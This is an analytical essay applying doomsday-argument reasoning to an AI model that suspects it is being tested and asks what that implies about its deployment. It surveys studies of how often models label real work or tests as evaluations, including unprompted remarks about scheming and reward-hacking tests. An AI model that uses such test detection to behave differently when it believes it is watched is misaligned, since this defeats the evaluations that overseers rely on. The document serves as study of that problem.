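# What an AI's experience of being tested implies about the scale of its deployment

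## Tests, deployment and the doomsday argument

The developer of an AI model runs it many times before release on tasks meant only to measure or check it, and usually continues these tests after release. If the model is good enough, customers then use it for real work, on a scale that may be small or enormous. The developer knows which runs are tests, but the model may not be able to distinguish them from real work, because tests often imitate it and the model has little information beyond the text it is given.

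Suppose a model is asked to tidy up the accounts of a small firm. The firm has a bland name, the invoices are oddly short, and one file contains an administrator's password that the task doesn't require. In its written reasoning, the model concludes that this is probably a test of whether it will misuse the password. That is an ordinary guess about its surroundings, but the model could go further and reason about its future. If it were going to do billions of jobs for real customers, tests would make up a tiny share of its work, and it would be unlikely to find itself in one. It might therefore suspect that it will never do billions of jobs, perhaps because the developer will shelve it or replace it within weeks.

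That further step goes from a fact about where one is to a conclusion about how much of something there will ever be. The doomsday argument has the same form, going from our place in the sequence of human births to the number of humans who will ever live. Philosophers have debated it for more than thirty years, and most of the tools for judging the model's inference come from that debate. These tools are easier to learn with examples about urns and people than with examples about software.

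### Episodes and instances

An *episode* is one run of a model on one task or conversation, from first input to last output. An *instance* is a running copy of the model. The model and the instance need separate names because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The instance working on the accounts has a single location that someone could be right or wrong about, but the model does not.

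An instance normally lasts for one episode and remembers no others, so the number of instances equals the number of episodes. The two numbers differ if someone gives an instance lasting memory, such as a file of notes that it carries from job to job. That instance might go through five hundred episodes and keep a tally of how many looked like tests. The instance with the accounts has no such tally because it has only one episode of its own to examine, though it may have learned a good deal in training about how developers test their models.

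A *test episode* is one that somebody runs to measure or check the model ("test" and "evaluation" mean the same thing here). In a *deployed episode*, the model does real work for a user or an organisation. Let T be the number of test episodes and D, the *scale of deployment*, be the total number of deployed episodes, past and future. Because D is a total rather than a rate, a model that millions of people use for a month could have the same D as one that a few laboratories use for ten years.

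"This episode is a test" is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about where one is in the world rather than about what the world contains. An instance could know T and D exactly, and even have read a transcript of every episode, and still not know which episode it was in. The puzzle is how such a belief could be evidence about D, which is a fact about what the world contains.

### Two urns

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, starts with an example that has an undisputed answer. One of two identical-looking urns holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You think each urn is equally likely to be the one with ten balls. You then draw a ball at random from the left urn and see that it is number 7.

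If the left urn holds ten balls, the chance of drawing number 7 was one in ten. If it holds a million, the chance was one in a million. The draw is therefore 100,000 times likelier on the first hypothesis than on the second, and this ratio is the *Bayes factor*: how many times likelier the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a simple form:

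odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The odds that the left urn is the small one started at 1 to 1 and are now 100,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.999%.

The *prior* odds, meaning the odds before the evidence, matter as much as the Bayes factor. Suppose the left urn came from a warehouse where only one urn in a million holds ten balls and the rest hold a million each. You draw number 7 again. The Bayes factor is still 100,000, but it now multiplies prior odds of roughly 1 to a million, so the probability that you have the small urn is only about 9%.

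A common objection is that any particular number is improbable, so drawing a 7 can't be much evidence about which urn you have. Bostrom replies that the odds change because the draw is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, not because it is improbable. If both urns held a million balls and differed only in weight, the chance of drawing number 7 would be one in a million for either urn, and you would learn nothing about which one you had. The exact number doesn't matter either. Suppose you learn only that the ball is numbered between 1 and 10. That was certain with the small urn and had a chance of one in 100,000 with the large one, so the odds change by the same factor.

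Another reason a low number must count against the large urn is that any number above 10 would have proved you had it. If a low number didn't lower the probability of the large urn, you could expect, before you looked, that seeing the number would make you more confident in that urn.

Bayes' theorem only combines probabilities that somebody has already supplied. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines a Mr Simpson who draws ball number 7 from one of two urns and insists that the odds between the urns are still fifty-fifty. Simpson accepts the theorem and agrees that the choice of urn was fair, but he denies that ball number 7 had a chance of one in ten on one hypothesis and one in a million on the other. The obvious way to challenge him is to ask what chance he would have given number 7 before he looked at the ball. It is much less clear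 what to ask when the "ball" is a person's own position in history.

### The Carter-Leslie calculation

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, the philosopher John Leslie began publishing a version in 1989, working from rumours of Carter's reasoning, and in 1993 the physicist Richard Gott published another, which he had found independently.

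In the form due to Carter and Leslie, the argument treats each human as a ball numbered by *birth rank*, their place in the order in which all humans are born. Bostrom takes the birth rank of people alive at the start of this century to be about 60 billion. He simplifies the future to two possibilities, in which the total number of humans ever born is either 200 billion, which he calls doom soon, or 200 trillion. The prior comes from ordinary evidence about risks such as wars, pandemics and asteroids. As an example, he sets it at 5% for doom soon and 95% for the long future.

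If you may reason as though you were a random draw from all humans, the chance of having your exact birth rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favour of doom soon. Prior odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95, which raises the probability of doom soon from 5% to about 98%.

Asking how early a person of rank 60 billion would be gives the same result. She would be in the first 30% of 200 billion humans, which is unremarkable, but in the first 0.03% of 200 trillion, so the ratio is again 1,000.

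The 98% figure is misleading on its own because it depends as much on the example's prior as on the argument. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives the update for any prior. If p is the prior probability of the smaller total, the probability after taking account of birth rank is p / (p + (1 − p)/1,000). The results for different priors follow.

| Prior probability of 200 billion humans | Probability after the birth rank |
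|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% |

The argument multiplies the odds of doom soon by 1,000 in every row. Whether doom soon ends up likely depends on the starting odds, which we can estimate only from ordinary evidence.

In *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, Bostrom reports that Leslie believes strongly in the argument and still gives a 70% chance that humans will colonise the galaxy. This shows, as Bostrom intends, that a believer need not expect an early end. The number is a little puzzling, though. To finish at 70% after the argument reduced the odds of a long future by a factor of 1,000, Leslie would have to begin about 99.96% sure of that future, whereas his prior for extinction within two centuries was around 5%. The comparison is rough, because those aren't quite the same hypotheses. Part of the gap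 may come from Leslie's further view, which Bostrom reports but does not share, that the argument is much weaker if the world is indeterministic.

Gott's version has no place for a prior. He reasons that if nothing is special about the moment when you observe something, then with 95% confidence it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its past duration. As Olum relates, Gott took our species to be 200,000 years old and arrived at a future of between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. Bostrom objects that someone with explosives in the truck and a plan to destroy Stonehenge tonight would be foolish to forecast its survival from its age. People usually know something relevant already, and a rule that ignores it will mislead them. The same applies to a model in a test, since the developer's plans and the model's price both bear on D before any test is considered. The Carter-Leslie form can take such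 knowledge into account, so it is the better pattern for the inference about deployment.

Even in that form, the conclusion is about how many people will ever be born, not when humanity will end. A much smaller human population could last for millions of years without reaching 200 trillion births. Bostrom adds that our descendants might become so different from us that they no longer belong in the count, in which case the argument would imply a transformation rather than a catastrophe. He thinks the argument ultimately fails, but that most of the quick refutations are mistaken.

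### Three assumptions about who is counted

Humans were not actually drawn at random from an urn, so the one-in-200-billion figure needs a principle behind it. The usual one is the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of actual observers or episodes, called your *reference class*.

Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, illustrates SSA with a world that consists of a dungeon with one prisoner in each of its hundred cells. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Every prisoner knows this, but none can see the outside of his own cell. Under SSA, each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, because 90% of the prisoners are in blue cells. The words "as if" in the definition matter because SSA is a rule about what to believe and makes no claim about how anyone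 came to be where he is. The answer is still 90% if the prisoners have been in their cells since birth and were never assigned to them by lottery.

In the dungeon, everyone knows how many prisoners there are. To model doomsday reasoning, we need a case where the number of people is uncertain, and Bostrom gives a minimal one. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine makes one room with a black-bearded man in it. If it lands heads, the machine makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man and the other with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and each man knows everything about the set-up except how the coin landed and the colour of his own beard.

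On SSA alone, a man in the dark should give tails a probability of 1/2, since the coin is fair. Then the light comes on and he sees that his beard is black. He was certain to see this if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1/2 chance of seeing it if the coin landed heads, because he might have been the other man. This gives a Bayes factor of 2 in favour of tails, so the probability of tails rises to 2/3. The doomsday argument uses the same calculation, with an early birth rank in place of the black beard.

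Under the rival principle, the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), before using other evidence, one weights each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in it that one might be. As Bostrom explains, a hypothesis with 2N observers then gets twice the credence of one with N, other things equal. For the man in the dark, heads means two observers and tails means one, so he should start by giving heads 2/3 and tails 1/3. Seeing his black beard then favours tails by the same factor of 2 as before, which brings him to 1/2 for each, the chance of the coin. In the human case, too, SIA's extra weight for the larger population exactly cancels the doomsday shift. SIA changes a person's starting odds but keeps the sampling step by which he learns from his beard or his birth rank.

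In a variant of the same experiment, the machine makes a black-bearded man in Room 1 whichever way the coin falls, and on heads it also puts something in Room 2. You know that you are the man in Room 1. If the thing in Room 2 would be another man, SSA without SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3, as above. If it would be a rock, the probability is 1/2, because you could never have been a rock and therefore learn nothing from not being one. So the probability of heads depends on whether the thing in Room 2 would belong to your reference class, even though you know you are in Room 1.

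The reference class excludes rocks and includes other people, but many cases are less clear. Bostrom lists chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who know nothing of the experiment, people who could apply SSA but happen not to think of it, and superintelligent computers. Elsewhere he gives candidates for the whole class, ranging from all conscious beings to only those aware of the doomsday argument.

The choice of class often makes no difference. If ten of the blue cells in the dungeon hold polar bears, a human prisoner should give blue a probability of 80/90 whether or not bears count as observers, because he knows he isn't a bear. Bostrom points out that the choice matters when the hypotheses disagree about how many members the class has. For a model in a test, they always do, because they disagree about D.

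## The argument from being tested to a small deployment

The instance with the firm's accounts has concluded that somebody is testing it. It needs four premises to get from that conclusion to a belief about D, the total number of deployed episodes. The philosophical literature doesn't seem to contain a standard statement of this argument, but its parts appear in the doomsday debate.

1. This episode is a test.
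2. I should reason as if this episode were a random draw from all my model's episodes, past and future.
3. The number of tests is about the same whether deployment is small or large.
4. What I know from other sources does not already rule out a small deployment.

The instance concludes that a small deployment is more likely than it would otherwise have thought, and perhaps more likely than a large one.

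Premise 1 is the observation, and an instance can be wrong about it. Premise 2 is the self-sampling assumption, with the episodes of a single model as the reference class. It needs the words "and future" because, before release, every past episode is a test, so an instance that counted only past episodes would be certain to find itself in a test and would learn nothing about D. Under premise 3, tests make up a smaller share of all episodes as deployment grows. Premise 4 is needed because a Bayes factor has to multiply some prior odds, and those odds may be heavily against a small deployment.

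### The calculation

A model with T tests and D deployed episodes has T + D episodes in all. If the present episode is equally likely to be any of them, the chance that it is a test equals the share of tests:

P(test) = T / (T + D)

Suppose the model has 1 million tests and either 1 million deployed episodes (*Small*) or 1 billion (*Large*). The chance of being in a test is then 1/2 on Small and 1/1001 on Large, so being in a test gives a Bayes factor of about 500 in favour of Small. If the instance initially gave Small a probability of 1%, its odds were 1 to 99. After it learns that it is in a test, the odds are about 500 to 99, and the probability of Small is 83%.

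The two deployments differ by a factor of 1,000, but the Bayes factor is only about 500. When T is the same on both hypotheses, the Bayes factor is the ratio of the total numbers of episodes, which here are 1,001 million and 2 million. Even if the model were never deployed (D = 0), the factor over Large would be only 1,001. Being tested is therefore strong evidence against an enormous deployment but only weak evidence for no deployment over a modest one, where the Bayes factor is 2.

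An instance that finds it is doing real work should shift toward Large. The chance of seeing this was 1/2 on Small and 1000/1001 on Large, so the odds move toward Large by a factor of about 2, and the probability of Small falls from 1% to 0.5%. The shift is slight because real work is unsurprising on either hypothesis. Before it looks, an instance has about a 0.6% chance of finding a test and raising its probability of Small to 83%, and a 99.4% chance of finding real work and lowering it to 0.5%. Weighted by their chances, these average out to the original 1%, as they should.

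The 83% depends heavily on the prior. From a prior of 0.1%, Small reaches 33%, and from 0.001% it reaches only 0.5%. Small becomes the more likely hypothesis only if its prior was above about 0.2%. Richmond (2008), in *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and Simulated Worlds*, describes the human doomsday argument as a lever that can multiply our prior probabilities but cannot determine them. An instance whose developer has already sold a year of heavy use to large customers may have such a low prior for Small that Small remains unlikely even after one test.

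Suppose the instance thinks D lies between a thousand and a trillion and gives every tenfold step in that range the same probability. It then starts with a one-third chance that D is below a million. If T is 1 million, finding itself in a test raises this chance to 90%, while the chance that D exceeds a billion falls from one third to about 0.01%. For any D well below T, the chance of being in a test is close to 1, so being in one barely changes the relative probabilities of those sizes. Well above T, each tenfold increase in D makes being in a test about ten times less likely, so the evidence counts mainly against deployments much larger than the number of tests.

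### Monton's argument without birth rank

The instance has not used its place in the order of episodes, and it may not know whether it is the model's tenth episode or its ten-millionth. The Carter-Leslie argument starts from birth rank, so the comparison might seem to fail at the first step.

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that you can make the doomsday argument without knowing your birth rank. You only need to know that you have a property you would expect the same number of people to have whether the total number of humans is small or large. His example is being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute on 9 April 2002.

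He first learns that somebody has this property. This doesn't change his probabilities, because the two hypotheses about the total number of humans agree on how many people were alive in that minute. He then takes into account that he is the person who has it. As a random draw from all humans, he was 1,000 times more likely to be that person if the smaller total is correct, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%, exactly as it did with birth rank.

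We can replace the property of being alone at that address with the property of being a test. A million episodes have this property rather than one person, but that doesn't matter because the number cancels when we divide one chance by the other. Premise 3 is Monton's condition applied to tests.

Monton's final version has a slightly weaker condition than his draft of the previous year. It requires only the same expected number of people on both hypotheses, while the draft required the same actual number. An instance that doesn't know T exactly can use the weaker condition, but for tests it is only roughly enough. Suppose T is equally likely to be 100,000 or 1.9 million, which still averages 1 million. The chance of a test on Large stays near one in a thousand, but on Small it drops from 50% to 37%, and the Bayes factor drops from 500 to about 370. Monton doesn't have this problem because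 one person is a negligible part of any human total, whereas tests are half of all episodes on Small.

Monton wanted to defend the self-indication assumption against an objection of Bostrom's, and Bostrom replied briefly in his annotated list of papers on *The Doomsday Argument*. He points out that everybody comes from some planet or region. If coming from a particular region were a reason to believe in fewer observers, everybody would have that reason, whatever their evidence.

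This is a fair complaint about a property chosen after the fact, but it doesn't apply to being a test. Most instances on Large are doing real work, which gives them evidence for a large deployment. An instance could have decided, before reading its first line, that a test would count as evidence for Small and a real job as evidence for Large.

The instance could still misuse Monton's recipe. The text of its episode, with the bland firm and oddly short invoices, is probably unique. If the instance assumes that exactly one episode would contain this text on either hypothesis, it gets the factor of 500 again. An instance in any deployed episode with a unique text would get the same factor by making the same assumption. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) raises a similar worry about doomsday reasoning in general. It argues that penalising hypotheses in proportion to their number of distinguishable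 observers leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being that exists.

Monton's condition blocks the misuse. A text of the kind customers send is much more likely to appear somewhere among a billion deployed episodes than among a million. The expected number of episodes with that text therefore grows with D, which outweighs the penalty and leaves the same slight preference for Large that any deployed episode provides. An instance can't get a factor of 500 from a property just because the property is rare or unique to that instance. It needs a reason to think that a larger deployment would not produce more episodes like its own.

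### Does the argument use rank after all?

Bradley (2005), in *No Doomsday Argument without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, replies that Monton's argument relies on knowledge of birth rank that Monton does not acknowledge. According to Richmond's account of the paper, Monton must choose a property that somebody would have even if the smaller total human population were correct. Learning that there had been a 500th President of the United States, for instance, would favour the larger population, because it would require a long future. Once you know that you have a suitable property, you know that you are among the first 200 billion humans, which is approximate knowledge of your birth rank.

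Bradley defends the doomsday argument in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, but he claims that it works only for someone who knows their birth rank. Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, finds Bradley's reply to Monton convincing, including the charge that Monton neglects observation selection effects, the ways an observer's situation limits what evidence they could have had.

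Bradley seems right about the Kentucky example. Monton can infer from the date alone that he lives in the period the two hypotheses share. In the two-urn case, learning only that the ball was numbered between 1 and 10 shifted the odds as much as learning its exact number, so knowing one's approximate rank is enough to produce the whole shift.

A shift in the odds toward the small urn doesn't always come from rank. Suppose that each urn contains one gold ball, which could have any of the urn's numbers. You draw a ball, see that it is gold and put it back without reading the number. The chance of this was one in ten for the small urn and one in a million for the large one, so the odds shift by a factor of 100,000 toward the small urn. Yet you haven't learned that the number was low, because if you have the large urn, the gold ball could be number 800,000.

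Instead, you needed to know about the whole urn, including the balls you didn't draw. Bradley's conclusion may allow for this case, because he says that the argument requires knowledge of birth rank *provided* we lack certain specific information about the future. People rarely know how many of their successors will have some property. Monton therefore had to use a property tied to a minute that had already passed, and the date also gave information about birth rank.

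A model might know more about its future than we do about ours, because its developer makes plans. If the developer runs all million tests before release, an instance in a test knows that it is among the first million episodes. Bradley's diagnosis is then correct, and the argument is the Carter-Leslie argument with episodes in place of people. If the developer has scheduled a million tests at random points over the model's whole life, however much customers use it, an instance can't infer anything about its rank from being in a test. The chances of being in a test are still 1/2 and 1/1001. The factor is 500 in both cases, so the inference doesn't depend on settling the dispute between Monton and Bradley, though it does require the number of tests to be fixed.

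An AI could also apply the human argument directly to its rank among all AI systems. It would notice that it is one of the earliest, at a time when their number is growing exponentially. If it treats itself as a random draw from all AI systems, it has a 95% chance of not being in the first 5%, so it would conclude with 95% confidence that the total will be less than twenty times the number so far. If that number doubles every year, it would reach the limit in a little over four years.

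This is a different argument, though it also has an AI worrying about how many AIs there will be. Its conclusion is about the whole population of AI systems, which could keep growing even if one model's deployment were small. Its evidence is also different, because it depends on how early an instance comes, whether that instance is being tested or doing real work. An early instance doing real work would have a reason for pessimism because of its rank, but a weak reason for optimism because of its work. Like Gott's version for humans, the twentyfold limit doesn't include a prior, so it leaves out anything the AI knows about chip factories or laws.

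### When testing grows with deployment

Premise 3 is a claim about how developers behave. It fits a fixed set of tests that the developer runs once before release, but not checks that continue for as long as customers use the model, such as a trial task that the developer slips in after every thousandth real job.

If all testing were of that second kind, being tested would not be evidence about the scale of deployment. With one test per thousand deployed episodes, Small has 1,000 tests among 1,001,000 episodes and Large has 1 million among 1,001 million. The chance of a test is 1/1001 in both cases, so the Bayes factor is 1. The instance may be surprised to find itself in a test, but equally so at any scale of deployment.

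A developer may well do both. The results below assume 1 million tests before release and further tests afterward at various rates. Small again starts at 1%.

| Later tests per 1,000 deployed episodes | P(test) on Small | P(test) on Large | Bayes factor for Small | Probability of Small afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 500 | 83% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.2% | 251 | 72% |
| 10 | 50.2% | 1.1% | 46 | 32% |
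| 100 | 52.4% | 9.2% | 5.7 | 5.5% |

One test per thousand episodes after release weakens the argument only moderately, because the tests before release still make up half of all episodes on Small. At ten per thousand, the instance should think Large more likely than Small, and at a hundred per thousand, it learns little from being tested.

Continued testing also limits the Bayes factor. If the number of tests is fixed at a million, the factor in favor of Small keeps growing with the size of the larger deployment, reaching about 500,000 for a trillion episodes. If there is also one later test per thousand deployed episodes, tests always make up at least 1/1001 of all episodes, and the factor never rises much above 500. Even a very low rate of continued testing therefore prevents the extreme factors against the largest deployments that make doomsday arguments so startling.

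The number of tests before release may also depend on D. A developer that expects a billion jobs has more to lose from a bad model and might run 10 million tests instead of 1 million. If only Large has the extra tests, the chance of being in a test under Large becomes 1/101, the factor falls to about 50, and the probability of Small ends at 34%.

The dependence could also run the other way, since worrying results may lead a developer to test a model repeatedly and then release it narrowly or not at all. With 10 million tests on Small and 1 million on Large, the factor rises to 910 and the probability of Small rises to 90%. This helps the argument less than the opposite case harms it, because the chance of a test on Small was already one half and cannot exceed one. Part of this inference also needs no random draw, since an outsider who learned that the developer had run ten times the usual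 number of tests could take it as a sign of trouble and expect a smaller release.

Premise 3 still isn't absurd, because a developer has to do some testing before it has any customers, and that testing doesn't automatically grow with later sales. But an instance that knows only that developers test their models doesn't know enough to use a factor of 500. It also needs some idea of how much testing happens after release, and whether the developer bases the amount of pre-release testing on the expected size of the release.

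### More tests instead of fewer deployed episodes

A test is evidence that T is large compared with D. Because both numbers are unknown, even a correct calculation doesn't determine whether the instance should lower its estimate of D or raise its estimate of T.

A third hypothesis, *Heavy testing*, has 1 billion tests and 1 billion deployed episodes. The chance of being in a test is 1/2, the same as on Small, so the evidence favours Heavy testing over Large by the same factor of 500. If the instance starts with 1% on Small, 1% on Heavy testing and 98% on Large, then after updating on being in a test it should have about 46% on Small, 46% on Heavy testing and 9% on Large. Heavy testing and Large both have a billion deployed episodes, so the instance should still think it slightly more likely than not that customers will use the model a billion times.

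The philosopher Timothy Chambers noticed a similar ambiguity in the human argument. Richmond reports that, according to Chambers, doomsday reasoning also implies that we have underestimated the chance that the human race began fairly recently. A person alive now is less unusual if few people will come after her, but also if few came before. Chambers calls this the Ussherian Corollary, after the bishop who dated the Creation to 4004 BC. He meant it as a parody, to show that anyone who finds a recent Creation unacceptable should reject the doomsday argument too.

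Richmond considers several replies and puts most weight on the fact that we have a good deal of evidence about past population, from archaeology and radiocarbon dating, but no comparable evidence about future population. A recent human origin starts with such a low probability that even a large factor in its favour may leave it low, whereas early extinction starts with a high enough probability for such a factor to matter.

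Monton can't make this reply so easily. If he appeals to what we know about past population, he relies on approximate birth rank, which his argument was supposed to avoid. If he doesn't, his reasoning supports a short past as readily as a short future. Monton requires his two hypotheses to agree on how many humans have lived so far, but Richmond calls this a stipulation without evidence.

The instance is in much the same position. To conclude that D is small rather than that T is large, it needs evidence about T from outside the present episode. If it has good reason to think that developers run about a million tests per model, Heavy testing has a very low prior probability and remains improbable after the instance updates on being tested. If it knows as little about T as about D, it isn't justified in holding T fixed and adjusting only D, as the calculation with only Small and Large does.

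The parallel with Chambers is even closer for the past part of D. Suppose the instance knows that its developer will retire the model tonight, but doesn't know whether customers have used it a million times or a billion. The chances of a test are the same as before, so being tested still favours a million by a factor of 500, even though the future is not in doubt. A test is evidence of a small total, and the total may be small because customers have hardly used the model so far.

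If the instance learns that there have already been 900 million deployed episodes, Small is false. The instance can still compare a total of 1 billion with a total of 10 billion, and the fact that it is being tested favours the smaller total by a factor of about 10.

The instance can also question whether it is in a test at all. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* discusses an argument similar to the Carter-Leslie doomsday argument, but based on our importance instead of our birth rank. According to this argument, it is very unlikely in advance that we are among the most important people who will ever exist, so we should become more confident that humanity will not outlast the present era. Mogensen thinks this avoids the flaw in the Carter-Leslie argument, but that we can resist the conclusion by becoming much less confident in one of its assumptions. Similarly, an instance that was 99% sure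 of Large has reason to reconsider whether the password file is part of a test before it stops believing that it has a billion customers.

### Scale and length

Even if the instance has good evidence about T and settles on a small estimate of D, it still doesn't know how long its deployment will last. A million deployed episodes could all happen in one day or be spread over 1,000 days. The developer might shelve the model after the first day, or the model might be expensive and good at only one thing, so that a few hundred laboratories use it for nearly three years.

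The human argument also estimates a total number of people, and it needs a further assumption to turn that total into a date. Wilson points to the recent rapid rise in population, so at present rates humanity would reach any given total quickly. Scientific American assumes a consistent birth rate, and notes that exponential population growth would bring the end closer.

Lewis (2009), in *A note on the Doomsday Argument*, argues that the evidence that favours a smaller human population may also favour longer survival.

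Such a case is easy to construct for a model. Suppose the developer plans either to sell the model cheaply to everyone or to reserve it for specialists. Under the cheap plan, customers will use it 10 million times a day for 100 days before a successor replaces it, so D is 1 billion. Under the specialist plan, it will be used 1,000 times a day for 1,000 days, so D is 1 million. If the developer runs a million tests under either plan, an instance that finds itself in a test should favour the specialist plan by a factor of 500, and that plan keeps the model in use ten times as long.

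D also leaves out how much work each episode contains. If each of the specialists' million episodes contained 40 hours of human work, the total would be about 20,000 years of full-time work. An instance that infers "they will shut me down within weeks" from "few deployed episodes" is also assuming something about how fast customers will use the model, which being in a test does not establish.

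## What a model can know about how often it is tested

The instance with the firm's accounts saw a bland company name, some short invoices and a password that the task doesn't need, and concluded from these that it was being tested. Premise 1, "this episode is a test", treats that conclusion as an observation. Because real instances can be wrong about whether they are being tested, the Bayes factor of 500 applies only to a hypothetical instance that can't be.

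### Looking like a test

Let s be the chance that a test looks like a test to the instance in it, and f the chance that a deployed episode does. A deployed episode that looks like a test is a false alarm. On average, sT of the tests look like tests, and the deployed episodes add fD false alarms. The chance that a randomly drawn episode looks like a test is therefore

P(looks like a test) = (sT + fD) / (T + D)

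With s = 1 and f = 0, this is the earlier formula for an instance that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that s is 0.8 and f is 0.05. On Small, 800,000 tests and 50,000 deployed episodes look like tests, which is 42.5% of all episodes. On Large, 800,000 tests and 50 million deployed episodes look like tests, which is 5.1% of all episodes. The Bayes factor in favour of Small is about 8, so the probability of Small rises from 1% to about 8%, rather than to 83%.

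Almost all of this loss comes from f. If the instance never raised a false alarm but still missed a fifth of its tests, the factor would stay at 500, because s would cancel. If it caught every test but raised false alarms at the same rate, the factor would be only about 10. Below, s stays at 0.8 and f varies.

| Chance that a deployed episode looks like a test (f) | s/f | Bayes factor for Small | Probability of Small afterwards |
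|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 500 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 445 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 223 | 69% |
| 1% | 80 | 38 | 27% |
| 5% | 16 | 8.4 | 7.8% |
| 20% | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3% |

Even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand more than halves the factor. On Large, there are a thousand deployed episodes for every test, so at that rate the model mistakes real work for a test about as often as it is tested, and at any higher rate it does so more often.

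The second column is a limit that holds for any pair of hypotheses. The chance that an episode looks like a test is an average of s and f, weighted by the shares of tests and deployed episodes. As long as s is larger than f, that average lies between f and s, so the chances on two hypotheses can't differ by more than a factor of s/f. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, looking like a test can't multiply the odds by more than 16, even if one hypothesis has no deployment and the other has a trillion deployed episodes. The limit assumes that s and f are the same on both hypotheses, but a larger deployment might bring in different customers, whose requests look more or less like tests.

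False alarms also change what the instance should think about its current episode. On Small, 94% of the episodes that look like tests are tests, compared with 1.6% on Large. If an instance initially gives Small a 1% probability and its episode then comes to look like a test, it should put the chance that it is in a test at about 9%. It can't first conclude that it is probably in a test and then infer D from that, because the first conclusion already depends on D.

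The two rates depend on the sign, so an instance that finds a more distinctive sign can do better. Suppose a certain suspicious file appears in one test in a hundred and one deployed episode in a million. Then s/f is 10,000, and finding the file gives a factor of about 450. The instance with the accounts needs to know how often real customers leave an administrator's password among their invoices.

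### How often real work looks like a test

OpenAI has measured f on its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify about 300,000 of its own real ChatGPT conversations as ordinary use or evaluations, reading each full transcript in a separate call. It classified 5.38% of them as evaluations. For six groups of actual tests, ranging from mathematics questions to scenarios that probe for scheming, it classified between 98.9% and 100% as evaluations.

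With these numbers, s/f is between 18 and 19. In the worked example, they give a factor of about 9.5 and raise Small from 1% to about 9%, so the invented rates of 80% and 5% were fairly close.

The sample leaves out business accounts, coding sessions and any conversation with an attached file, so it probably would not have included the job with the firm's accounts. The separate call also read each transcript from outside and answered a direct question. An instance in the middle of a job has seen less and may not be thinking about tests.

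The false alarms seemed to come largely from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. A homework problem can have exactly the same wording as a benchmark problem, so no amount of intelligence would remove that mistake. If a test is any episode that somebody runs to check the model, the classifier was right about the users who were trying it out. The argument still fails, because the number of such tests grows with the number of users. They add the same amount to the formula's numerator whether we count them as false alarms or as testing that grows with deployment.

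*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate in a comparison of real coding sessions. Six models each judged about 50 sessions from each of the six, answering two questions about whether the session was an evaluation. The average score was about 0.5, where 1 would mean that every answer was "evaluation". If f were really 0.5, even a model that recognised every test would get a factor of only 1.5 in the worked example.

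That 0.5 may not reflect what a model believes while it is working, because a question that mentions evaluation can itself prompt the answer "evaluation". Li and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the chance that a judge rates a random test as more test-like than a random real episode. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Across 12 models and 746 transcripts, the scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. The score depends on how a judge ranks the transcripts, not on how many it suspects are tests, so it doesn't reveal f.

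The same study found that the verdict depends on the model's reply as well as on the user's request. Average scores were between 0.39 and 0.49 when judges saw only a user's first message and their own reply to it, and between 0.57 and 0.72 when the reply came from the original session instead. An instance that looks back over its work may therefore be reacting partly to the style of the replies, which isn't evidence of who sent the request.

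An earlier experiment, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, also found that models were too suspicious. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts where a model used tools. On chats alone, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for human reviewers. All the models guessed "test" too often, even though tests made up half of the transcripts, far more than the thousandth they would make up on Large.

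### Suspicion that nobody asked for

The instance with the accounts raised the possibility of a test without being asked, which is much rarer than saying "evaluation" when asked. Williams and colleagues also had a monitor search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The monitor found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations, or roughly 50 out of 299,000. It found them in 26.8% of the tests for scheming, 1.2% of the tests for *reward hacking* (getting a high score by cheating), and none of the tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming.

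These rates give quite different results in the worked example. The third row covers the case where a tenth of the million tests are for scheming and the model stays silent in the rest.

| Sign of a test | s | f | Bayes factor for Small | Probability of Small afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate call says "evaluation" when asked | 99% | 5.38% | 9.5 | 9% |
| The model volunteers it, all tests for scheming | 26.8% | 0.018% | 300 | 75% |
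| The model volunteers it, a tenth for scheming | 2.7% | 0.018% | 65 | 40% |
| The model volunteers it, all tests for reward hacking | 1.2% | 0.018% | 32 | 24% |

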